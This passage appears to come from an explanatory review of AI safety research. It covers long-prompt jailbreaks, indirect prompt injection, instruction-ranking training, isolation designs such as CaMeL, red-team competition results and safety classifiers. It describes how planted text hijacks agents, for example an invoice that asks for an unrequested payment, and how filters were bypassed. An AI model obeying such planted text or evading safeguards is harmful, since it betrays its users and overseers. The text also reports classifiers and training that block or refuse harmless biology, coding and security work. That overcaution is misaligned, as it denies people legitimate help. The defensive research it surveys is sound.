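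The scoring makes these falls look larger than they are. For the long version, each model was given the instruction once before the document and once after it, and had to reply safely both times. If the two results were independent, a model that was safe 77% of the time in each position would pass both only 59% of the time. This accounts for much of the fall in some models, such as Gemini 1.5 Flash, which went from 77.3% to 53.0%, but it cannot account for all of the results. Squaring each model's short-prompt rate gives a rough estimate of its score if the document made no difference, and 15 of the 16 models scored below that estimate. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimate is 55%, about four times its actual score.

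The documents added content as well as length. Nearly a quarter of the instructions asked for a summary or a rewrite, and a model can hardly produce an unsafe one without a document to work from. A document about a crime may also supply harmful details that the model then repeats. Lu and colleagues found that relevant documents made replies less safe, which fits this explanation, but they found that longer inputs did too.

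Testing models only with short prompts can be misleading. Among the eight open models in the benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B ranked second on short prompts and seventh on long ones.

### When length does not help the attacker

Long prompts help an attacker only if they weaken a model's refusals more than its competence. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) measured both in *When Refusals Fail*. They gave four models harmful tasks that required several steps with simulated tools, such as a search engine, along with harmless versions of the same tasks. They then padded the prompts with up to 200,000 tokens. To make sure the tasks weren't too hard for the models, they used the easiest ones, with detailed instructions.

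Padding affected the models differently. GPT-4.1-nano, a small model that accepts a million tokens, refused about 5% of harmful tasks with no padding and nearly 40% with 200,000 tokens of random text. Grok 4 Fast refused about 80% with no padding and far less as the padding grew, but the paper is inconsistent about the size of the drop. The rate fell to about 10% according to the abstract, but halved according to the results section. GPT-5 refused very often throughout. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less with moderate padding, then more as the prompt neared its context limit.

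The fall in Grok 4 Fast's refusals was largely useless to an attacker because the model's performance dropped sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, although it accepts two million. At 200,000 tokens, it scored zero even on harmless tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and its score on harmful ones fell to a third of its original level. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 completed somewhat more of the harmful tasks with up to 50,000 tokens of padding, probably because it refused slightly less while remaining competent.

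A change in the refusal rate alone therefore doesn't show whether a model has become more or less safe. The rate may fall because the model can no longer follow the task and produces nothing useful, or rise for reasons that have little to do with safety. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals they saw. They also found that a small share of refusals came only after the agent had begun the task, when it might already have gathered information or used a tool.

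### Which explanation fits?

Researchers have suggested several reasons why length itself should matter. One is that developers do most of their safety training on short inputs, so a model that can read very long documents may not have learned to refuse harmful requests in them. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt called this kind of gap mismatched generalisation. If that is right, training on long inputs should help. *LongSafety* (2024), which is separate from Lu and colleagues' benchmark of the same name, tried this. After fine-tuning on long safety examples, some open models matched or beat closed commercial ones in tests of up to 32,000 tokens.

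The result supports the explanation but does not prove it. The models had been trained on five of the ten tasks in the project's test. The test was also multiple-choice, and a model that can pick the safe option may still write something unsafe.

Another explanation is that the model may give less weight to the developer's safety instructions at the start of a prompt as the prompt gets longer. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) tested this in *Constitutional Adapters* on Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. They put safety instructions at the start of a prompt and a known jailbreak at the end, with up to 65,536 tokens from *The Horse in History*, a 1908 book, in between.

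Without filler, one set of instructions improved the model's resistance to the jailbreak by about 21 percentage points and another by about 43. The benefit shrank as the filler grew, and eventually the model did worse with instructions than without them, given the same filler.

Fading attention explains most of this result. It also fits Chen and colleagues' finding that an example of a refusal had little effect at the start of a prompt and a large effect at the end. But it cannot explain why the model did worse with the instructions than without them, since a model that simply ignored them should have done equally well either way. Something else must have contributed, and Lowet and Kurzeja's experiment does not show what.

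Fading attention to instructions also cannot explain the results for the undefended model, which had no instructions. It resisted the jailbreak 44.8% of the time without filler and 52.5% of the time with 8,192 tokens of filler. Resistance then fell to 45.9% at 32,768 tokens and 35.9% at 65,536. A tester who stopped at 16,000 tokens would have concluded that filler made the model safer.

The remaining explanation is that a long prompt overloads the model. In *Safety Context Injection*, Xu, Chang and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem, "long-context dilution", in which an attacker spreads harmful intent across many harmless-looking details so that a simple filter misses it. A model tracking a lot of material might miss it for the same reason. If overload is the cause, safety and competence should decline together, as they did in Grok 4 Fast. But GPT-4.1-nano became less competent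 and refused more. Overload may explain why models behave erratically on long prompts, but it does not predict whether a particular model will refuse more or less.

Researchers can distinguish the fading of instructions from the other explanations by moving or removing the instructions and seeing what changes. Separating the effect of safety training on mostly short prompts from the effect of overload is much harder. A very long prompt is both unlike most of the safety training and harder to process, so either could produce the same failure. Researchers could test this with two copies of a model that handle long documents equally well, training only one to refuse harmful requests in long prompts. If only that copy began refusing reliably again, the gap in training would be the likely cause. The 2024 fine-tuning project comes closest to this experiment.

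### Defences that do not depend on distance

If written instructions weaken with distance, a developer can try a defence that acts on every token. Lowet and Kurzeja compared several such defences. The simplest, refusal steering, uses the average difference between a model's activations for harmful requests that it refuses and harmless ones that it answers. Adding a small amount of that difference to the activations at every position pushes the model towards refusing, wherever the request appears in the prompt.

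The researchers also built more elaborate versions they call constitutional adapters. Claude Opus 5 wrote about 18,000 documents showing an AI system acting on the principles in Anthropic's published constitution for its models. It wrote a similar collection based on a handbook about careful work that contained nothing about values. The researchers trained a small add-on for the model on each collection, then subtracted the second from the first to keep the effect of the principles and remove that of the documents' general style. Some add-ons changed the model's activations, and others slightly changed its weights. None of the training documents contained a harmful request or a jailbreak.

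Refusal steering and the adapters kept working as the filler grew, while the written instructions failed. This supports the idea that distance was the problem, since steering and the adapters are equally close to every token. It also suggests a weakness in the defence that Xu and colleagues propose, in which a separate system analyses the user's prompt and inserts a report on its risks before the prompt. If the prompt is very long, the report will be far from the end, and written instructions that far away had stopped helping in Lowet and Kurzeja's test.

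Defences inside the model also have drawbacks. In tests of excessive caution, the adapters raised the model's refusal rate on harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points, and they lowered its scores in coding and tool use. Attacks that continued over several turns succeeded almost every time against the undefended model, and the best adapters improved its resistance by about 30 points on average, so roughly two in three attacks still worked. The filler test used only one family of jailbreak, because the success rates of the others varied too much with length even on the undefended model. Lowet and Kurzeja did not test attackers who had full access to the model and could tailor an attack to the adapter.

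### From small models to frontier ones

Most of the detailed evidence comes from small models, because researchers need a model's weights to observe or change its activations, and the developers of most frontier models do not release them. Lowet and Kurzeja's largest model had 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its weights), and Chen and colleagues mapped the drift only in models with 7 and 8 billion. The drift and the fading of instructions may also occur in much larger models, but these experiments do not show this.

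Some of the other studies tested larger commercial models, but most of those models are now old. Anil and colleagues' power law comes from models released in 2023, and Lu and colleagues' benchmark covers models only up to 2024. The closest evidence on a recent frontier model comes from Hadeliya and colleagues, who found that refusals by GPT-5, released in August 2025, did not decline as the padding grew. This is encouraging, but the test could not separate the effect of the model's training from that of any filter the company providing access may have applied. The harmful tasks were also worded so plainly that GPT-5 refused most of them from the start. Padding might matter more for a disguised request that the model only just recognises as harmful.

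None of these studies tested Claude Fable 5 or the models that have since replaced GPT-5, such as GPT-6 Astra. They also covered little of the prompt length that current models accept. The documents in Lu and colleagues' benchmark average about 7,000 tokens, less than 1% of a million-token window. Hadeliya and colleagues tested prompts of up to 800,000 tokens, but only on GPT-4.1-nano. At that length, the model refused less often than at 200,000 tokens, and its ability to carry out tasks had declined further.

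## Why does a model obey text hidden in a file?

An instruction planted in a file can redirect a model even when the prompt is short. Developers train models to follow instructions written in ordinary language, which files also contain. The model has only its training to rely on when working out which sentences to follow and which to treat as content.

### Why a database can keep code and data apart

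Databases once had a similar problem. When a visitor searched for a product by name, early shopping sites often pasted the visitor's words into a command written in SQL, the language that programs use to query databases. A visitor who typed a piece of SQL instead of a product name could change the command, and perhaps read or alter the whole database. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries. The site sends a command with a blank for the visitor's words, and the database treats whatever fills the blank as a product name, even if it is valid SQL.

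A database handles instructions and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives this explanation in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the centre published in December 2025. He warns security professionals against relying on the comparison between the two attacks, and doubts that anyone will fix prompt injection as completely as programmers fixed SQL injection.

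A model has to learn how much weight to give the role markers described earlier, so the markers alone do not solve the problem. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes two ways models learn this. Developers deliberately train them to prefer higher-ranked instructions, and the example conversations used in other training reinforce the habit, because the assistant in them almost always does what the system message asks. The model develops a strong tendency to follow higher-ranked instructions, but a particular piece of text may still overcome it.

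In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out that a model connected to a search engine or an inbox also reads text written by strangers. Most researchers had until then assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues named attacks through such text indirect prompt injection. They compared reading the text to running an unknown program, because it could change what the model did next. They demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on test applications built with GPT-4, and listed possible harms including data theft, fraud and messages that spread from one email assistant to another. The demonstrations showed that the attack was possible, but not how often it would work.

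### Models go by how text sounds

A model that has learned to recognise roles should act differently when a sentence moves from one role to another. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a version of GPT-3.5 trained to rank its instructions. The developer's system message limited what the model could help with, and an extra sentence told it to disregard those limits. When the extra sentence came from the user, the model correctly refused 99.8% of the time. When it came from the developer, who was entitled to lift the limits, the model still refused 99.2% of the time. The original model, without this training, refused 100% and 74% of the time respectively, so it distinguished the two roles better. The training had apparently taught the model to recognise a suspicious kind of sentence regardless of who wrote it.

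The team then trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, on harmless examples and found that it learned other shortcuts. The developer's instruction always came at the start of the prompt in these examples, so the model learned to treat whatever came first as authoritative. When the researchers put harmless general sentences before the real instruction, the model's success rate in one test fell from 100% to below 50%. More varied examples reduced the problem, but the team expected any new training set to create new shortcuts.

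In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify role labels from models' activations. They put identical passages of web text under five different labels, so the probe could learn only the labels' effects. They then applied it to text whose style didn't match its label. Text that read like a user's request registered mostly as user text, even when it was labeled as tool output. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the probe found the least role confusion and 70% where it found the most.

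The labels must have some effect, or the probe could not have learned to detect them. A model represents the difference between text from a user and text from a web page, but the style of the text can outweigh it. This evidence comes from open models, such as gpt-oss-20b, as do the studies of activations in long prompts.

### One bad invoice among forty

Suppose an accounts clerk asks an assistant to summarise forty invoices in a table of suppliers, amounts and due dates. One invoice contains text asking the assistant to schedule a payment the clerk never requested. The system can block the payment at several points.

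When software opens the files, a detector could scan them for text that seems addressed to an AI system. The software could then leave out the suspicious invoice, remove the passage or warn the clerk. Leaving out the invoice would stop the attack, but the clerk's table would be missing a row. A false alarm would also leave a row missing. If the detector wrongly flagged a hypothetical 1% of clean invoices, about a third of batches this size would include at least one false alarm.

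The software then passes the invoices to the model and should label them as tool output, which ranks lowest. If it pastes them into the clerk's message instead, the model may mistake the planted text for the clerk's request. *When Context Gets Root* treats correct labelling as a security requirement for this reason.

When the model reads the invoices, it would ideally summarise the bad one like the others, ignore the request in it and warn the clerk. Silently ignoring the request would also prevent the payment, but a warning would let the clerk check whether the supplier is genuine.

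If the model does try to schedule the payment, the model or a separate system can still stop it by checking, before each use of a tool, whether the action serves the clerk's request. Here that is easy to judge, because making a table does not require a payment. It would be much harder if the clerk had asked the assistant to pay whatever was due.

The most reliable protection is to give the assistant no payment tool for this task. David C recommends that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. A supplier cannot schedule payments from the company's account, so an assistant reading the supplier's invoice should not be able to either. If the task involves payments, the system can require the clerk to approve each one, although a clerk who approves dozens a day may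 stop checking them closely.

Controls on actions do not protect the contents of the table. An attacker could plant text telling the model to report a different amount, and the controls would not block this because the clerk asked the model to write amounts in a table. Greshake and colleagues included manipulated summaries in their list of harms. If the detector and the model both missed the planted text, someone would have to compare the table with the invoices to find the error.

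### Why ordinary surroundings make the judgment harder

Invoices routinely contain instructions, such as to pay within 30 days or quote a reference number. Files in a software project specify which components to install and which commands to run. An assistant would be of little use if it ignored all of these, so it cannot treat an instruction or a technical-looking passage as a sign of an attack. It has to judge whether each instruction, given its source, serves the user's purpose. Kolter's warning about passages resembling code is consistent with Ye and colleagues' finding, because a model may give text some of the authority of the material it normally acts on if the style is similar.

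The planted text is also a very small part of the material, so if a detector gives each file a single score, one hostile sentence may barely change that score. Cloudflare's *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Security Auditors* (2026) found that AI models missed more malicious scripts when text meant to mislead the models made up only a small share of the file. A more sensitive detector would catch more attacks but raise more false alarms. Even at a false-alarm rate of 1%, if one invoice in 10,000 contained an attack, staff would see about 100 false alarms for every real attack.

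### What the competitions found

The largest measurements come from two public competitions that Gray Swan ran with support from the UK AI Security Institute and several developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers the first, held in March and April 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers the second, which mostly tested models from the second half of 2025.

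| | *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | Dziemian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks allowed | By the user or through planted material | Through planted material only |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |

In the 2025 competition, contestants tried to make agents with simulated tools break their rules, for example by showing one patient's medical records to another. They succeeded against every model on every kind of behaviour tested. Attacks through planted material succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks by the user. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, at 36.8% and 4.2%. The two kinds of attack were not spread evenly over the same scenarios, so how the attack was delivered may not explain the whole difference.

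The organisers then replayed 4,700 of the successful attacks against 19 models. With one attack per scenario, models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and with ten attacks per scenario, most models broke them in nearly all scenarios. Every attack had already worked on at least one model, so the results show how agents cope with an attacker who already has many working attacks.

The later competition made success harder in one respect, because the agent had to carry out a specified harmful action and then give the user a final reply with no sign of it. Each scenario began with an ordinary task, such as checking for urgent emails, and the contestant controlled part of one item that the agent would read. Many of the harmful actions looked routine, such as marking an email about a contract deadline as read so that the user would miss it. In other respects, contestants had an easier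 task than a real attacker, because they could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for.

Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least resistant. Contestants still attacked Opus 4.5 successfully in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. Attacks succeeded 4.82% of the time against agents using tools such as email, 3.13% against agents operating a screen and 2.51% against coding agents, so a technical setting does not always favour the attacker. The team suggests that its coding scenarios, based on real transcripts, may have resembled the models' safety training.

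A rate of 0.5% may understate the risk, because most of the contestants' attempts were failed experiments. Attacks that had worked on a Claude or GPT model worked again at least half the time when the team reran them. The 44 selected attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 also succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against each of the other models, while none of the selected attacks that had beaten the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5.

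The two competitions cannot show whether agents became safer, because the 2025 study divided successes by user sessions, the 2026 study divided them by attempts, and only the 2026 study required concealment. Both found, as Davies did, little connection between a model's general ability and its resistance. In the 2026 study, the correlation between attack success and GPQA scores was −0.31, which was not statistically significant. The team also switched off reasoning in most models to compare them fairly, which may have made some of them easier to attack.

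Gray Swan's commercial interest could bias these results too, and some of Dziemian's co-authors work for companies whose models were in the competition. But contestants did not know which model they were attacking, which leaves less room for bias. According to Kahn, Gray Swan opened a larger contest on indirect prompt injection in October 2026, with $300,000 in prizes.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

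In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models to rank instructions by their source. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of example. In some, the lower-ranked instruction was compatible with the higher-ranked one, as when a customer asks a car-sales assistant to speak Spanish, and the model learned to follow it. In others, the two conflicted, and the model learned to reply as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. To simplify, they taught the model to ignore every instruction in a web page.

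The training improved resistance even to kinds of attack it had not included, but it also made the model refuse some harmless requests. Wallace and colleagues noted that a model could avoid prompt injection by never following lower-ranked text, but that this would badly damage its ability to follow instructions.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a later OpenAI study, state the ranking as a formula. Let B₀ be all possible replies and C₁, C₂ and so on be the replies that each source would accept, from the highest-ranked source to the lowest. At each step:

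Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any reply satisfies both, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

The model therefore follows a lower-ranked instruction only if doing so does not break a higher one. In the invoice example, the two instructions do not strictly conflict, because an assistant could make the table and also schedule the payment. So the rule protects the clerk only if the model understands a request for a table as ruling out payments that nobody asked for.

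Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini against another model that kept revising its attacks in response to the results. Paid red-teamers, who could also revise their attacks, broke 36.2% of tasks before the training and 11.7% after it, or 7.1% when a second copy of the model checked the replies. On a fixed set of prompt injections, the trained model's score rose from 44% to 100%. A perfect score on fixed attacks therefore did not guarantee resistance to adaptive ones, although the two tests used different tasks.

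The training made the model slightly less useful. Scores on science and mathematics questions hardly changed, but the model's win rate against OpenAI's older o1 in typical conversations fell from 71% to 66%, and a measure of user preference fell from 0.46 to 0.40. The training included exercises that penalised needless refusals. Leaving them out raised average robustness from 94.1% to 95.7% but cut the helpfulness score from 0.773 to 0.613.

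OpenAI now trains its released models against GPT-Red, an internal automated attacker. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 97% on several tests of indirect injection, with no loss of capability and no rise in needless refusals. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), a secondhand account of results on a Gray Swan benchmark, reports that attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol had a 20.0% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts, compared with 2.0% for Claude Opus 5. The two results for GPT-5.6 Sol are compatible, because a 1.5% chance of success per attempt would give about 20% over 15 independent attempts.

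Training on more attacks does not always help. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment that trained two versions of a small model, Qwen3-4B, each on successful attacks from a different automated tool. The version trained on 7,132 attacks was hijacked in as many as 19 of 40 difficult tasks, and the version trained on 4,282 in no more than 11. The researchers think the larger collection mostly repeated the same few tricks in different words. This fits Wang and colleagues' suspicion that models learn to recognise familiar attacks instead of learning whose instructions to follow.

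The researchers' method, PIPETTE, rewards the attacking tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check each action against the user's request. After training, the agent completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, up from 61.86%, so the training did not make it overcautious. Attackers who revised their text over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. An existing detector called PromptGuard blocked slightly more injections in one test, but it discarded every document it flagged, and the agent finished only 16.19% of the users' tasks.

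### Marking untrusted text

A developer can also mark a file's contents as data, for example by enclosing them in tags. David C cites research by Microsoft showing that such marks make attacks harder. The marks are easy to add and hardly restrict what the assistant can do, but the model still has to learn to treat the marked text as data.

Guo and colleagues tested reminders, which repeat the higher-ranked instruction after the untrusted text. Reminders made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust but slightly less capable. In the model that had already learned the ranking, reminders and other simple additions reduced capability more for each gain in robustness, and some made the model less robust.

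*ASIDE* (2025) describes a mark that an attacker cannot write. The method rotates the embedding of each data token, the list of numbers that first represents the token inside the model, by 90 degrees. The same word is therefore represented differently in an instruction and in an invoice. Several open models trained this way separated instructions from data much better and were as useful as before. The tests covered only single exchanges, where it is clear in advance which text is data. In a long conversation, a user may ask the assistant to follow a checklist in a file, and the software would have to decide whether the checklist was still data.

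### Keeping the reader away from the controls

The methods above try to improve the model's judgment. David C argues that a model will always be "inherently confusable", and that developers should limit what a confused model can do. CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) at Google and ETH Zurich, does this by dividing the work between two models. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, explains how the design works.

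One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. For the invoices, the plan would open each file, extract the supplier, amount and due date, and add them to a table. Another model reads the files and extracts these values, but it cannot use tools or send instructions back to the first model. Ordinary software carries out the plan. It records where each value came from and who may see it, and checks these records against rules before using any tool.

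The planted request for a payment therefore reaches only the model that reads the invoices. Even if the request fools that model, the model can only return values, and the plan contains no payment step. If the clerk also wanted to email the table to a manager, the rules could block sending it to an address that came from an invoice. As with other controls on actions, the model can still return a wrong amount.

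This protection comes from the structure of the system, as it does in a parameterised query, so it does not depend on recognising an attack. But the design is less flexible, because the planner has to anticipate the steps before anything reads the files. It suits the invoice table much better than a request to deal with whatever is in the inbox. Someone also has to write the rules, and rules that are too strict will block legitimate work. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that some features of Python make it hard to check in advance where a plan will send information.

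A simpler design removes powerful tools whenever a model reads untrusted text. This reduces usefulness more, because an assistant that reads strangers' emails could no longer send replies on its own.

### When the user is the attacker

CaMeL protects an honest user by treating the user's request as trusted and the files as untrusted. This doesn't work when the user is the attacker. Someone can put a request for dangerous information in one of forty uploaded documents, then tell the assistant to answer the question in that document. The planner will treat this as the task. The rules check where information came from and where it may go, so they don't block the reply, because the user supplied the documents and is entitled to see the answer. Removing the assistant's tools does not help either, because the harm is in the text of the answer.

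Ranking instructions helps somewhat more, because the developer's system message ranks above the user's messages. When Guo and colleagues put a safety policy in the system message, their training cut unsafe behaviour from 6.6% to 0.7%. But the model still has to recognise that a request breaks the policy, and it may not if the request is disguised.

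## What do filters outside the model catch, and what do they miss?

A safety classifier checks the content of requests and replies, regardless of who wrote them, so it can stop a malicious user whom limits on tools would not. It is also separate from the model, so a prompt that weakens the model's refusals may not affect the classifier. Much of the detailed evidence on these classifiers comes from Anthropic, which builds them and has an interest in showing that they work.

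### From written rules to a trained filter

A classifier learns from labelled examples, and a company cannot easily collect enough real requests for help with chemical weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead generated examples from written rules. They called these rules a constitution, which is separate from Anthropic's published constitution for its models. The rules for chemical weapons restricted buying, purifying and mass-producing controlled chemicals, but permitted listing common medicines and explaining school chemistry. Without the permitted categories, the classifier would block far more harmless chemistry.

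A language model with no refusal training wrote requests in every category and answered them. The team translated and reworded these examples and applied known jailbreaks to them. Another automated process generated new attacks, including very long and multi-turn ones. After adding harmless material from contractors, the team trained language models to tell the permitted examples from the restricted ones. If a new danger appears, the developer can rewrite the rules and generate new examples.

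### Checking the request, the reply or both

An input classifier checks the whole prompt before the model replies. An output classifier has less time, because users expect to see a reply as the model writes it. Sharma and colleagues built one that estimates, after every token, how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the reply, but it can't take back words the user has already seen.

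An output classifier that reads only the reply can miss harm that depends on the question. For example, "Yes, double the amount" could be about a cake recipe or a poison. An exchange classifier therefore reads the prompt first and then checks each part of the reply alongside the prompt.

### What the 2025 tests showed

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype with both an input and an output classifier, and about 183 actively took part. The team offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that got detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The team estimated that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give, although nine contained answers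 to more than six.

Partial success helps an attacker less when a weapon takes many steps to make. The team assumed that an attacker had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, based on its most successful participant. If the steps were independent, the chance of getting detailed answers for all of ten steps would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

The prototype withstood thousands of hours of human attacks, but it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it far too strict to sell. A later version refused only an extra 0.38% and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, but it covered only chemical weapons. The drop in successful jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, mentioned earlier, was measured on this later version, using automated attacks. When the team applied the improved method to the prototype's broader rules, the filter refused about 1.74% of traffic.

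The contest also exposed problems outside the classifiers. The team traced one apparent universal jailbreak to a software error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply. Some of the top attacks scored well mainly because their answers were so long that they were likely to include the terms the automated grader checked for.

### The version of January 2026

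A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported two gaps in the older design. Some harmful requests got past the input classifier because they were scattered through harmless material, and some replies got past the output classifier because they made sense only alongside the request. The team replaced both classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which took 50% more compute to run.

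To reduce the cost, the team put a smaller classifier in front of the main one. The smaller one checked every exchange and passed about 10% on to the main one. It could be oversensitive because a flag at this stage did not block the user.

In the final version, a probe on the model's activations, like the one Ye and colleagues used to study roles, does the first screening. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe passes on about 5.5% of traffic, and the system then combines its score with the second classifier's:

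z = 0.55 · z(probe) + 0.45 · z(classifier)

The team counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
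| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is the drop in the refusal rate. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final rate of 0.05% with 0.38% in 2025, but their rebuilt version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%, so most of the drop came before the new architecture.

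The gain in robustness is less certain because so few attacks succeeded. If the first and last systems in the table were equally hard to break and attempts were independent, a result at least this favourable to the last one would still occur about 15% of the time. The team also changed some of the questions, the rewards and the guarded model between tests.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours, but a bounty programme may not attract the strongest attackers. Participants found no universal jailbreak for the two-classifier cascade either, but experts outside the programme found one with considerable effort and automated tools.

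### Why most blocks can be mistakes

Because harmful requests are rare, most of a filter's blocks can be mistakes, as with the invoice detector. Suppose 100 of every 1,000,000 requests are harmful, and a filter catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It blocks 95 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of the requests it blocks are harmful.

A developer can change the balance by moving the threshold at which the filter blocks a request. The table compares the filter's original setting with a narrower and a wider one, again with invented figures.

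| Setting | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 80 | 1,000 | 7.4% |
| Middle: catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Wide: catches 99%, wrongly flags 5% | 99 | 49,995 | 0.2% |

Moving from the middle setting to the wide one stops four more harmful requests but blocks 39,996 more harmless ones, or about 10,000 for each harmful request stopped. That might be acceptable when the harmful request is for help with a biological weapon, but far too many when it is for a rude joke.

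Anthropic's 0.05% figure amounts to 500 blocks per million requests. If 100 of the million were harmful and the filter caught 95 of them, about 19% of its blocks would be correct. Nobody outside the company can work out the real share without knowing how many requests are harmful.

### Fable 5's safety margin

For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What the filter should do |
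|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing code that exploits a flaw | Block until Anthropic can better restrict access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
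| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

The boundary between high and low risk depends partly on what other models can do. Finding a software flaw counts as high-risk if widely available models could not find it, and low-risk otherwise. The classifier may have to judge this before anyone knows what flaws the code contains, and the right answer will change as other models improve.

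Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, so that only those that look clearly safe get through. It calls this band of blocked requests a "safety margin". Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, which corresponds to the wide setting in the table above. The margin makes some jailbreaks less serious, because an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary may reach only harmless material.

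Opus 4.8, which takes over blocked requests, lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk tasks, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A mistaken block does less damage than an outright refusal because the user still gets a reply, but they lose the abilities they chose Fable 5 for. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reports that the model performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, because the filter so often sends those tasks to Opus 4.8.

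How often this happens depends heavily on the subject. Over 95% of sessions were unaffected at launch, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis saw the fallback on roughly 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions, while another, Vals AI, recorded refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. A filter that rarely triggers on average can therefore still make the model almost unusable for a particular profession. In its launch announcement, Anthropic conceded that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal".

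After a reported bypass led to Fable 5's brief suspension in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding and debugging more often. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist quoted by Willison, objected that the requests in the report were defensive and that blocking them would make the model worse at fixing bugs. She objects to the rule itself, so a classifier that applied it more accurately would not resolve her objection.

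For biology, by contrast, Anthropic reduced the blocking after launch. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, then retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks, where a weaker model answers instead, fell by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, which was Opus 5 by the time of the announcement. These subjects are hard to divide into safe and unsafe. For example, the researchers who developed the blood-pressure drug captopril began by isolating toxic components of snake venom. The announcement doesn't report how many harmful requests the new classifier misses, so readers cannot tell how much of the improvement came from better accuracy and how much from a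 narrower safety margin.

The same question arises with Fable 5.1, released in September. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, people using Claude Code can expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity filter. This is partly because Anthropic now lets the model look for software flaws. Writing exploits and running penetration tests still trigger the fallback.

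### Why long and mixed inputs are hard to check

To check everything the model reads, a filter has to read it too. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the cybersecurity filter for Claude Opus 5 covers files, memory, search results and connected tools, any of which can trigger a fallback. This closes an obvious gap, but a file the user has barely looked at could now cause a false alarm.

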